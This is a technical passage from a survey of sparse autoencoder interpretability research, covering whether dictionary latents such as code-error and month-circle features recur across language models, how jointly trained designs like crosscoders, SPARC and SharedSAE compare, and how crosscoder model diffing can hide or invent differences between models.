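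A concept without its own latent may still be represented by a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could pick out with one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state. They also couldn't tell whether coverage depends on the text used to train the dictionary or on the text used to train Sonnet, since the two were very similar.

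### Code, places and languages

Templeton and colleagues describe families of latents, including those for famous people, countries, programming syntax, errors in code and positions in a list. They also found latents for security flaws, bias, flattery and deception. Some of these are much more abstract than the latents Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer transformer, which often just predict likely nouns from a text's general subject.

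The code-error latent is the most carefully tested example. It fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function. When the researchers forced it to three times its highest normal activation, Sonnet produced an error message for code that had no errors. When they forced it to a large negative value on faulty code, Sonnet gave the result the correct code would have produced. So the latent affects the output in the way its label suggests. It probably doesn't cover all errors, and the researchers suspect that many other latents respond to particular kinds.

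Other code latents are less general. Those for basic syntax, which the researchers chose because they fire on Python, also work to some extent on Java but not on more distant languages such as Haskell. Finding "code" latents in two dictionaries therefore doesn't show that the dictionaries contain the same features.

Latents for places recur in smaller models too. Lan and colleagues' country groups in Pythia and Gemma contain latents that fire strongly on a country's name. Many of Sonnet's country latents also fire on text that describes the country, so latents in the same family may not be equivalent across models.

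Latents for particular languages or scripts appear in very different models. Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer has latents for Arabic script and Hebrew. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba, with about 32,000 to 128,000 latents per layer. When a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the researchers ranked the latents by how strongly they fired on that answer and found one for Chinese near the top. Suppressing it removed the Chinese text. Another latent, for classical Chinese, shifted the continuation of a modern story into a classical style.

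Larger models can also represent a concept independently of language. Templeton and colleagues ran the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge through Sonnet in six languages, including Korean, Russian and Greek. The latent for the bridge had the highest average activation in all six. This latent and the one-layer transformer's script latents both show that a dictionary can capture something about language, but they are clearly different features.

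### Months in a circle

Calendar latents provide better evidence because their arrangement matches across models, as well as their subject. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied existing GPT-2 dictionaries and dictionaries they trained on three layers of Mistral 7B. They grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, rebuilt the activations using only the latents in one group, and plotted the results along the main axes of variation. In both models, one group formed a circle of months in calendar order and another formed a circle of weekdays. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

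The researchers first identified these circles by eye, so they may have noticed only what they were looking for. But they also scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on how hard each was to break down into simpler features, a measure that doesn't depend on the calendar. The weekdays ranked 9th and the months 28th.

A circle fits in two dimensions, but an SAE is likely to use many latents for it. The sparsity penalty that encourages absorption is also lower when one latent points directly at an activation than when two latents add up to it. The SAE therefore tends to learn a separate latent for each part of the circle that the model often uses.

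*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that in tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday, Llama-3.1-8B's activations clustered around seven points on the circle, with few in between. Seven latents would be a natural way to divide such a circle, so separate dictionaries would probably agree on it more often than on a continuous one. If the activations were spread evenly, the random seed could largely determine where the latents pointed, as it did for the features that Gerasimov and colleagues placed in a plane. Gupta and colleagues did not test months.

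Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's representation of Monday towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues' results in Llama-3.1-8B cast doubt on that interpretation. The time of day moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

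The evidence for Llama 3 8B is of a different kind. Engels and colleagues didn't use a dictionary for this model. They gave it questions such as what month is four months from January, and found the circle directly in the activations on the name of the starting month. They then tested whether Llama and Mistral use the circle. If month $\alpha$ has a number from 1 to 12, its position on the circle is

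$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{12}\right).$$

The researchers replaced the starting month's position on the circle with another month's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as copying in the whole activation from a question about the other month. The circle therefore contains most of the information about the starting month that these models need for the task.

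Representing months in a circle doesn't mean a model calculates by moving around it. GPT-2 has a circle too, but it answered only 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, compared with 125 for Mistral and 143 for Llama. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B is nearly perfect when the answer falls in the same year but does poorly when it falls in the next. Rotation wouldn't explain these errors, because on a circle four months after November is no harder than four months after January. Engels and colleagues' near-perfect score for Llama 3 8B may be higher partly because they took the highest-scoring month name as the model's answer, even if another word scored higher.

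The shape may come from the training text. Gupta and colleagues cite research showing that similar geometry can arise from statistical regularities in the data. Neighbouring months probably appear in similar contexts, since people write about snow in both January and February, and any model that captures those similarities could represent the months in a circle. The three models seem to share this arrangement, which is stronger evidence of similarity than a shared label, but they may not use it in the same way.

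### Thirteen families in four models

Ognev and colleagues used a stricter test. They took 13 concept families reported by Bricken and colleagues and by Templeton and colleagues, and looked for each in a shared dictionary of 32,768 latents trained on all four of their models. For each family, they wrote eight matched pairs of texts and measured how much more strongly each latent responded to one side of the pairs than the other. They kept a latent only if this difference went in the right direction in all four models, then ranked the remaining latents by their smallest difference in any model.

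Latents can easily pass this first step by chance. If each latent responded randomly and independently in every model, one in 16 would pass, or about 2,000 in total. The real number would be lower because most latents wouldn't fire on so few texts, but some would certainly pass by luck. The ranking helps because a high position requires a clear difference even in the weakest model.

The second step was to check the passages from held-out text on which the leading latent fired most strongly. If they reflected a related topic and not the concept itself, the researchers rejected the latent. For example, a latent for crime could pass a test for deception if the deceptive texts happened to mention crimes. Most candidates failed. Ognev and colleagues describe six survivors:

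| The latent responds to | Words in its strongest examples | Distinct passages among the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive judgements | superb, magnificent | 38–43 |
| Negative feeling | terrible, harsh, grotesque | 30–32 |
| Conjecture and possibility | perhaps, probably | 35–40 |
| Hypothetical statements | would | 40–43 |
| Programming operations | read, expand | 8–9 |
| Commands at the start of a sentence | give, use, listen | 38–40 |

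The ranges in the last column cover the four models. The latent for positive judgements responded to both English and French test texts, and the one for negative feeling responded to texts about wrongdoing as well as texts about distress. These two are the best evidence that the shared latents can respond to more than particular words. The programming latent is the least certain, because the text contained little code and a single passage supplied up to 44% of its strongest examples.

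Some of the strongest examples don't fit the labels well. For the command latent, the top example in Qwen3 is a passage about extinct armoured mammals that contains no command. For the conjecture latent, the top example in Llama-3.2 is a plain statement about the history of a steel plant. The passages are excerpts, so the relevant words may lie just outside them, but the labels probably oversimplify what the latents detect.

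None of the survivors is a latent for a person, country or month. That isn't evidence that models lack shared latents for these subjects, because Ognev and colleagues do not list the 13 families or say why each failure occurred. Their dictionary has a latent for month names, which they found by another method. The low success rate may also be due to the dictionary's small size or the use of only eight pairs of texts. However, training encouraged the four models to use the same latents, so the test was easier in one respect than finding the same families in four separately trained dictionaries.

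### What a shared label can establish

The main weakness of recurrence by label is that researchers usually find what they search for. Templeton and colleagues mostly looked for latents by giving Sonnet a text about a concept and inspecting which ones fired. The Qwen Team similarly compares average activations on texts with and without some property. In a dictionary of millions of latents, such searches will nearly always turn up a candidate. Reports then tend to describe the clearest cases, and Templeton and colleagues say that their detailed examples are not representative. Without a list of the concepts that researchers searched for but didn't find, the successes are weak evidence of how much two models share. The London boroughs and the 13 families are informative because they include failures.

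Latents that share a label can also differ greatly in when they fire. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate whether the text was relevant to a latent's concept when the latent fired, and strong activations scored well. They had more difficulty measuring how often a latent fails to fire when its concept is present. Suppose a long text mentions Canada 100 times, and each of two models has a latent that fires only on those mentions but misses half of them at random. The label "Canada" fits both latents, but they would fire together on only about 25 mentions and have a correlation of about 0.5.

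Automatic labels also introduce errors. In Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary, one latent was labeled "possessive form" based on its strongest examples in Qwen3 and OLMo-2, but "word-initial uppercase fragment" based on those in Gemma-3. The second label also appears on other latents unrelated to possessives. Comparing dictionaries by these labels would miss this match and produce several false ones.

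More careful labelling gives better results. Ognev and colleagues labelled 90 latents separately for each of four models, using that model's strongest examples, and compared the labels only after finishing all four. The labels described the same concept for 88 latents and partially agreed for the other two. Of these latents, 24 concerned particular words, 51 phrases or grammar, and 15 abstract topics or patterns of discourse. But most of the 90 came from a pool that the researchers had chosen partly for high correlations between the models. The result therefore shows that latents which fire together usually deserve the same label, but not the converse.

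Similar training text could also explain why feature families recur. Almost any large collection of web pages mentions countries, months and famous people often enough for a big dictionary to give them latents. Since even a transformer with random weights can produce latents for single words, a latent for the word "March" in two dictionaries is weak evidence that the models learned the same thing. This explanation works less well for Sonnet's code-error latent, which distinguishes a misspelling in a program from the same misspelling in a sentence. Finding a latent in a separately trained model that passed the same tests, including those of its effects on output, would be much stronger evidence than finding matching latents for a country name.

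Ognev and colleagues tried to rule out the influence of shared text by testing their dictionary on Wikipedia after training it on FineWeb-Edu. The median correlation between models fell only from 0.79 to 0.72. They conclude that the agreement comes from the models and not from the shared training text. The test shows that the agreement isn't limited to the collection used to train the dictionary. However, it doesn't change the text the four language models were trained on, and models that learned from similar web pages could agree on Wikipedia for that reason alone.

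## Training one dictionary on several models

Separately trained dictionaries may divide the same features differently, which complicates matching their latents. Researchers can avoid this by training a single set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several models at once. Latent 500 is then the same latent in every model, and one description of it could apply to all of them. However, this training rewards agreement between models, so agreement is harder to interpret than it is between separately trained dictionaries.

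### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which reads several activation spaces together and rebuilds each from one sparse code. If $x_m$ is model $m$'s activation on a token, the code and the reconstructions are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{m} W_{\text{enc}}^{m} x_m + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_m = W_{\text{dec}}^{m}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}^{m}.$$

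Each model has its own encoder matrix, which turns that model's activation into one score per latent. For each latent, the crosscoder adds up the models' scores and then applies the ReLU. Every encoder produces the same number of scores, so the models can have different widths. Latent $i$ has a single activation $z_i$ but a separate decoder direction $d_i^m$ in each model, so the models' axes don't need to line up.

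The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert x_m - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^m \rVert_2 .$$

The penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of the lengths of its decoder directions. If two models share a feature, and each needs a decoder direction of length 1 at an activation of 1, a shared latent has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, the same as two separate latents. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the shared latent's penalty would be only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which would encourage the crosscoder to merge latents. Lindsey and colleagues preferred the sum of lengths for finding latents that belong to one model. It still gives some incentive to share, because a shared latent takes up one place in the dictionary instead of two.

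Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model it was fine-tuned from. Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned decoder directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two models have much the same axes, and unrelated models would not be expected to show the same alignment. A crosscoder can also cover more than two activation spaces, and Lindsey and colleagues trained another on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes.

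A crosscoder can't show whether two models would activate a latent on the same text, because it computes only one activation for all the models. Researchers instead compare the lengths of the latent's decoder directions, which can reveal latents that only one model uses. Using a crosscoder also requires running every model, even to study just one.

### Universal sparse autoencoders

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the second limitation by computing the code from one model at a time. At each training step, they picked a model $i$ at random, encoded its activation, and used the result to rebuild the activations of every model $j$:

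$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{i}(x_i - b_i)\big), \qquad \hat{x}_j = W_{\text{dec}}^{j}\, z, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_j \lVert x_j - \hat{x}_j \rVert .$$

A code computed from any one model's activations must contain enough information to reconstruct the other models' activations. After training, researchers can run each model separately and compare the codes.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a universal SAE with 6,144 latents on the final layers of three image models, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. More than 1,000 latents fired about equally often in all three models, though not necessarily on the same parts of the same images. Only about 27% of firings in DINOv2, 34% in SigLIP and 33% in ViT coincided with firings of the same latent in both other models.

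Latents that often fired together also tended to contribute more to reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.89 among latents with at least 1,000 joint firings. Thasarathan and colleagues concluded that the most important concepts are also highly universal. But their measure of importance depends on a latent's average activation. Latents that fire often have a higher average activation and more chances to fire together, so some of the correlation comes from frequency alone.

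Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each model and paired its latents one-to-one with those of the universal SAE. Only 23% to 38% of the pairs had decoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The researchers took this as a sign that joint training finds shared concepts that separate training may miss. It could equally mean that joint training tends to produce compromise latents that fit no single model especially well. Some mismatch would be expected anyway, since even two SAEs trained separately on the same model often contain different latents.

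### Shared selection in SPARC

The universal SAE encourages models to use the same latents but does not require it. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, made it a requirement. They first compute each model's scores for all latents,

$$h_m = W_{\text{enc}}^{m}(x_m - b_m) + c_m ,$$

where $b_m$ and $c_m$ are learned offsets. They then add up the scores and keep the same $k$ latents for every model:

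$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_m h_m\Big), \qquad z_{m,i} = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{m,i}) & \text{if } i \in I,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each model keeps its own activation strengths. The loss has one term for reconstructing each model's activations from its own code and another, the cross-reconstruction loss, for reconstructing them from every other model's code. This requires $M^2$ reconstructions per step for $M$ models, compared with $M$ for the universal SAE.

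Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested SPARC on images processed by DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, and on the images' captions processed by CLIP's text encoder. For each latent, they took the 50 examples that activated it most strongly in each model and measured how much the examples' labels overlapped. The average overlap was 0.80 for SPARC and 0.22 for the universal SAE. Codes from one encoder explained an average of 51% of the variance in the others with SPARC, and 29% with the universal SAE.

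Shared selection accounts for most of the label overlap. The overlap was 0.73 with shared selection but no cross-reconstruction loss, and 0.26 with the loss but no shared selection. But shared selection also makes a high overlap easier to get. A latent can be active only on examples where the joint selection included it, so its top 50 examples in each model come from the same limited set. The overlap would be fairly high even if the encoders ranked those examples quite differently.

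### How SharedSAE selects latents

SPARC has two problems when applied to language models. It selects features by adding the models' raw scores, so the model with the largest activations has the most influence. And because training uses only these combined scores, selection may be poor when it relies on one model's scores. The SharedSAE design of Ognev and colleagues addresses both problems.

SharedSAE was trained on the same aligned text from Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 as the separate dictionaries, again with 32,768 latents and at most 128 active. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so SharedSAE has as many parameters as four separate dictionaries of the same size. It could still save work, because researchers could describe the latents once instead of four times.

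Each encoder first produces a non-negative activation for every latent:

$$a_m = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{m}(x_m - b_m) + c_m\big).$$

The selection then follows one of two rules, each used half the time during training:

$$I = \begin{cases} \mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_m \dfrac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\Big) & \text{joint selection},\\[2ex] \mathrm{TopK}(a_u) & \text{selection by one random model } u. \end{cases}$$

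In the first rule, dividing by the length of $a_m$ puts all the models on the same scale. Ognev and colleagues call the result a model's vote. Suppose two models are choosing one latent out of three. Model A has the activations (0, 3, 4), and model B has (800, 600, 0). The raw sums are 800, 603 and 4, so the first latent would win even though A doesn't use it. After division by their lengths, 5 and 1,000, A's vote is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and B's is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The votes sum to 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8, and the second latent wins because both models use it. Model B's activations return to their full size for reconstruction.

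The typical activation lengths of the four language models span three orders of magnitude, a wider range than for A and B. When Ognev and colleagues added the activations without normalising them, Gemma-3 contributed 93% of the total. With normalisation, each model contributed about a quarter.

The second rule prepares the dictionary for use with a single model. A selection made from Gemma-3 alone explained 73% of the variance in Gemma-3's activations with the rule, but only 16% without it. Both results come from an earlier, smaller set-up that Ognev and colleagues used to test the parts of the design.

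Whichever rule applies, all four models are rebuilt from the same set $I$. If $d_i^m$ is again latent $i$'s decoder direction in model $m$, the reconstructions are

$$\hat{x}_m = b_m + \sum_{i \in I} a_{m,i}\, d_i^{m}, \qquad \hat{x}_{m \to m'} = b_{m'} + s \sum_{i \in I} a_{m,i}\, d_i^{m'} .$$

The first rebuilds model $m$ from its own code, and the second rebuilds model $m'$ from model $m$'s code. The factor $s$ corrects for the difference in scale between the two models on that token. With $N$ models and a normalised squared error $E$, the loss is

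$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m E(x_m, \hat{x}_m) + \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m \neq m'} E(x_{m'}, \hat{x}_{m \to m'}),$$

plus a small term that revives dead latents. The second sum is the cross-reconstruction loss, which pushes the models to give each latent similar relative strengths.

Calculating $s$ requires the target model's activation, which is unavailable when only one model is running. Ognev and colleagues also tried replacing $s$ with a learned constant for each model. This lowered the cross-model explained variance from 0.602 to 0.545 in the smaller set-up, so the cross-model figures below are somewhat optimistic.

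### Reconstruction and agreement on four language models

When each model selected its own latents, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, which is 96.6% of the 83.1% explained by four separate dictionaries. Ognev and colleagues also put the reconstructions back into the models and measured next-token prediction. On a scale where 0 is replacing the layer with its average activation and 1 is leaving it unchanged, SharedSAE scored 0.957 and the separate dictionaries 0.963. The gap was larger on a more sensitive measure, the divergence between the original and altered predictions, which was 0.330 for SharedSAE and 0.274 for the separate dictionaries. Most of that gap came from Qwen3.

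Latent activations correlated much more strongly across models with SharedSAE than with matched separate dictionaries. When each model selected latents on its own, the median correlation between a latent's activations in different models was 0.785, and 86% of latents were above 0.5. For the best matches between separate dictionaries, the median was 0.428, and 35% were above 0.5. SharedSAE's 0.785 was also slightly higher than the 0.77 that Ognev and colleagues found between two separate Qwen3 dictionaries with different seeds.

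On a typical token, about 59 of the 128 latents selected separately for each model were common to all four. When the researchers shuffled latents among others of similar frequency to estimate the overlap expected by chance, only about three were shared. Reconstructions using only the shared latents explained 72.5% of the variance, compared with 74.6% for an equal number of each model's own strongest latents.

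Some of the clearest shared latents fire rarely. One fires on about 50 of every 100,000 tokens, and the 15 positions where it activates most strongly are the same in all four models, each time on the word "free". Two others both respond to "United", so the shared dictionary splits features as ordinary dictionaries do.

Joint training helps less when the test concerns broad subject matter. In Ognev and colleagues' test with ten content categories, matched latents from separate dictionaries already retained about 97% of the original detectors' precision, and SharedSAE retained nearly all of it. Joint training mainly improves agreement about individual tokens, where the separate dictionaries differed more.

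Automatic descriptions were also only partly successful, and most latents did not get a good one. For a sample of 100 latents, the researchers generated one description per latent and scored its clarity in each model. Only 10.6% of the scores reached their threshold of 0.9. The separate dictionaries did no better, at 4% to 10%. Descriptions that reached the threshold in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four, so a good description usually carries over to the other models.

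Ognev and colleagues trained the earlier designs on the same text and models:

| Design | Explained variance | Cross-model explained variance | Median correlation | Latents in common, of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries | 0.831 | – | 0.428 | – |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.749 | 0.785 | 59 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.640 | 0.00 | 50 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.663 | 0.00 | 49 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | – | – | – |

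In the first column and the last two, every design except the crosscoder selects latents from one model at a time. The crosscoder always uses all four models. Cross-model figures for SharedSAE and SPARC use joint selection.

The two zero medians overstate the disagreement between SPARC's models, which still have 49 latents in common on a typical token, nearly as many as SharedSAE's. When each model selects latents alone, Gemma-3 uses only about 7,700 different ones, while OLMo-2 uses about 31,000. Within the smaller group, SPARC's latents correlate at 0.74 to 0.77 between Gemma-3 and the other models. Many of the latents outside it are rarely used and show no agreement, and they bring the medians to zero because a median counts every latent equally.

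A fairer comparison takes the 13,065 most frequently selected latents in each design and counts how many of the 50 positions where a latent activates most strongly are the same in two models. The median is 33 for SharedSAE, 28 for the universal SAE, 19 for SPARC and 13 for matched separate dictionaries. SharedSAE is still ahead, but by much less. SharedSAE's developers ran these comparisons and used shorter training runs for the universal SAE and SPARC, so some of the remaining gap may be due to the difference in training. The universal SAE and SPARC were also originally built for other kinds of models.

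### Whether shared latents should share a direction

In all of these designs, a latent has a different decoder direction in each model. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the universal SAE and SPARC therefore align only the numbering of concepts, while the concepts themselves remain specific to each model. Their alternative, which they tested on image models, first uses a fixed random projection to give all activations the same width. One encoder then serves every model, and a learned gate $g$ between 0 and 1 divides each latent's activation between a shared dictionary and a private one:

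$$\hat{x}_m = (z_m \odot g)\, D^{\text{shared}} + (z_m \odot (1-g))\, D_m^{\text{private}} .$$

For ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the shared and private dictionaries together explained 60% of the variance. The shared dictionary alone explained 54%, and the private ones alone explained 11%. These figures don't measure how much the models have in common, because the loss includes a separate term that rewards reconstruction from the shared dictionary alone.

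There is also evidence against using common directions. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) compared a single SAE trained on both image and text embeddings with two separate SAEs whose latents the researchers paired afterwards. The separate SAEs recovered features more accurately, aligned them better, and were better at matching images with text than jointly trained alternatives. One likely reason is that a concept can have different directions in the two kinds of embedding, so a single dictionary has to compromise between them or use two latents. SharedSAE avoids that compromise because each model has its own decoder, but the result still shows that joint training isn't always better than careful matching.

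### Whether training creates the agreement

The main objection to all these results is that the training objective rewards the agreement that researchers then find. SharedSAE's joint selection forces a latent to be inactive on the same tokens in all four models, which guarantees some correlation. Under joint selection, the median correlation is 0.901 for SharedSAE and 0.937 for SPARC, but SPARC's median falls to zero when latents are selected separately for each model.

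The 0.785 agreement was measured with each model selecting latents alone, but selections were still shared during training. In half of the training steps, one model's selection was used to reconstruct the activations of all four. This pushed the encoders to select latents that also suited the other models.

To find out how much the cross-reconstruction loss contributes, Ognev and colleagues trained a version without it, using the smaller set-up:

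| | With the loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of separate dictionaries' explained variance | 0.945 | 0.943 |
| Median correlation between models | 0.874 | 0.698 |
| Strongest positions in common, of 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Cross-model explained variance | 0.602 | 0.042 |

The correlation fell but remained substantial, so this loss doesn't create all of the agreement. But the models still had to use the same selected latents during training, so the 0.698 correlation reflects both whatever the models have in common and the effect of selecting latents together. The experiment can't separate the two.

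Cross-model reconstruction almost disappeared without the loss, so SharedSAE learns it mostly because its objective requires it. Reconstruction can fail even when latents correlate well, because correlation ignores scale. Suppose two latents always fire together, with strengths of 4 and 1 in model A but 1 and 4 in model B. Each latent could correlate perfectly between the models, yet A's code would give B's decoder the wrong mixture. A single correction for overall scale wouldn't fix this.

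The first row of the table better supports the idea of shared features. Adding the cross-reconstruction loss made the codes far more alike without making any model's own reconstruction worse. If the models had mostly unrelated features, we would expect reconstruction to suffer when they were forced to use interchangeable codes. Since a model's activations can be divided up in many nearly equivalent ways, the loss may favour divisions that work for all four models. On this view, training produces the agreement, but the models have to be similar enough to use interchangeable codes without reconstruction getting worse.

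Ognev and colleagues also compared decoder directions, which the loss does not compare directly between models. For latents that all four models use, the SVCCA score was 0.34, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the pairs. The RSA score was 0.31, compared with 0.00 after shuffling. The shared latents therefore have somewhat similar relations to one another in each model. This agreement is much weaker than the agreement in firing, and it isn't fully independent of the objective, because each decoder learns from codes that the objective has made similar.

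The SVCCA score is lower than the 0.70 that Lan and colleagues reported for two Gemma-2 models, but their score probably depended on very few directions. A random score of 0.17 over thousands of latents suggests that Ognev and colleagues compared many more directions, which is a harder test. The RSA score of 0.31 is higher than the 0.195 for the Gemma-2 models, though the dictionaries and the choice of latents also differ.

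Ognev and colleagues also tested SharedSAE on artificial data with 512 known concepts and three synthetic models of different widths. Forcing the models to share latents recovered the concepts as well as matching up separate dictionaries did, while recovery collapsed in a control without sharing. This shows that sharing does not hurt recovery when the models have the same concepts. A more informative test would give the models partly different concepts and count how often SharedSAE merges two concepts that only tend to occur together, such as fur and dog bodies, an example from Olah and colleagues.

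The models could also show some agreement because they process the same text, even if they have learned nothing similar. Training SharedSAE on one ordinary model and one with random weights would help measure this, because the random model could contribute little beyond the identity of nearby tokens. It would also help to know whether the same shared latents recur across seeds. Three SharedSAE runs differed by at most 0.003 in explained variance, but they could have reconstructed the activations about equally well with different latents.

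### Adding a model to a finished dictionary

If a shared dictionary captures features that language models generally have, it should also work for models that had no influence on it. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on three of their four models, froze it, and then added the fourth by training only that model's encoder, decoder and offsets. The existing models selected the latents for half of these training steps, and the new model selected them for the rest.

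They repeated this, leaving out each of the four models in turn. When each added model selected features by itself, it reached 97% to 98% of the explained variance of a separate dictionary given equally short training, or roughly 94% to 96% of that of a fully trained one. The median correlation between added and existing models was 0.785, the same as when all four were trained together.

The method also worked for models that were less like the originals. Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces ordinary attention in three of every four blocks with a linear form that uses less compute, reached 97% of the variance explained by its own dictionary. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B slightly exceeded the variance explained by their own dictionaries. To use the new model alone, it was again essential to let that model select features during training. For Qwen3.5, this raised the explained variance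 from 35% to 78%.

These results answer part of the objection. The new model could not have shaped the frozen latents, so the dictionary isn't just a compromise among the models present at the start. However, the new encoder is still trained to agree with the existing models, so the 0.785 partly reflects that training. High explained variance is not enough to answer the rest of the objection, because a new encoder and decoder with 32,768 latents amount to a complete SAE. They could reconstruct the new model's activations well while using the latents for something else.

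The steps where the existing models select the latents provide better evidence, because the new model's encoder can't determine which latents are used. In the four tests with one model left out, the shared dictionary still explained 94% to 96% as much variance with this selection as separate dictionaries with the same training budget. The latents that the other models selected on each token were therefore also useful for the new model, although its encoder could still adjust their strengths.

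For comparison, Ognev and colleagues tested two other ways of adding a model, which further reduce the influence of training. In the first, they fitted a linear map from the new model's activations to Qwen3's and then used Qwen3's existing encoder. The map is trained to predict activations, not to make latents agree. Excluding the artificially high agreement with Qwen3 itself, the median correlation with the other models was 0.722 for Gemma-3 and 0.757 for Qwen3.5. A linear map can therefore recover most of the information needed to activate the shared latents from the new models. Reconstruction was much worse, at 67% to 69% of what a separate dictionary achieved, because the activations had to pass through Qwen3's space and back.

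In the second, the new model had no encoder. The researchers took codes from an existing model, which specify which latents are active and how strongly, and trained only a decoder to rebuild the new model's activations from them. This explained 80% as much variance as a separate dictionary for Gemma-3 and 88% as much for Qwen3.5.

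## Latents that appear in only one model

A shared dictionary can also reveal differences between models. If a latent helps reconstruct only one model's activations, that model may have a feature the other lacks. Researchers call this comparison model diffing, and have mostly used it to study what fine-tuning changes. The results need careful interpretation because the way a shared dictionary is trained can hide real differences and create false ones.

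### Relative decoder norm

The usual test, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced along with the crosscoder, compares the lengths of a latent's decoder directions in the two models. If the latent is no use for rebuilding model B, training has no reason to give its direction in B any length. Jiralerspong and Bricken express this as a relative decoder norm,

$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert_2}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^B \rVert_2}.$$

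A latent whose decoder directions have lengths of 0.9 in model A and 1.0 in model B has a value of 0.9/(0.9 + 1.0) = 0.47, so it looks shared. A latent with lengths of 0.9 and 0.03 has a value of 0.97, so it looks exclusive to A. The formula requires the two models' activations to be on comparable scales, because a model with larger activations needs longer decoder directions.

Two models can appear to share a latent based on its decoder lengths yet use it at different rates, because decoder lengths show how much a latent contributes when it is active, not how often it is active. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, trained crosscoders on a small reasoning model before and after it learned from a teacher model that scored its answers token by token. In one setting, the decoder lengths were almost the same before and after. But when the researchers encoded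 each version's activations separately, a latent for the word "Wait" fired 35% less often after training.

### How a joint loss hides differences

A crosscoder has a limited number of latents, and its loss adds up the reconstruction errors for both models. Suppose there is room for one more latent. Using it for a feature that both models have might remove one unit of error from each, or two in total, while using it for an equally strong feature that only one model has would remove one. The crosscoder will therefore tend to learn the shared feature first, and may never learn the exclusive one.

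Jiralerspong and Bricken tested several types of crosscoder on synthetic data where they knew which concepts were exclusive to one model. Every type learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report a preliminary observation that exclusive latents tended to fire often and to mix several meanings. The same bias toward shared concepts might explain this, if it left only a few latents to cover many differences.

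### How an L1 penalty creates false differences

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an L1 penalty can make a shared latent look exclusive to one model.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes 1 unit to a chat model's activation and 0.3 units to the activation of the base model it came from. If we fix the latent's activation at 1, the best decoder length $\ell$ for a contribution $c$ minimises

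$$(c-\ell)^2 + \lambda \ell, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \ell = \max\!\left(0,\; c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, the decoder vector has length 0.6 in the chat model and zero in the base model. The relative decoder norm is then 1, although the feature is almost a third as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

The second problem is latent decoupling. Because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones, the crosscoder may represent a common feature with one latent for the chat model and different ones for the base model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of latents like this, one exclusive to each model, with identical decoder directions.

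To detect both problems, they take a latent's direction in the chat model and ask how much of it is present in the base model. For each latent $j$, they find the scaling factor $\beta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert \beta\, z_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $z_j(x_i)$ is the latent's activation on input $x_i$. They do this with $y_i$ as the base model's reconstruction error, where a shrunken feature would end up, and again with $y_i$ as its reconstruction, where a decoupled one would. They then divide each factor by the corresponding factor for the chat model. In the example above, the ratio for the errors would be 0.3. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the chat model only if this ratio is below 0.2 and the ratio for the reconstructions is below 0.5.

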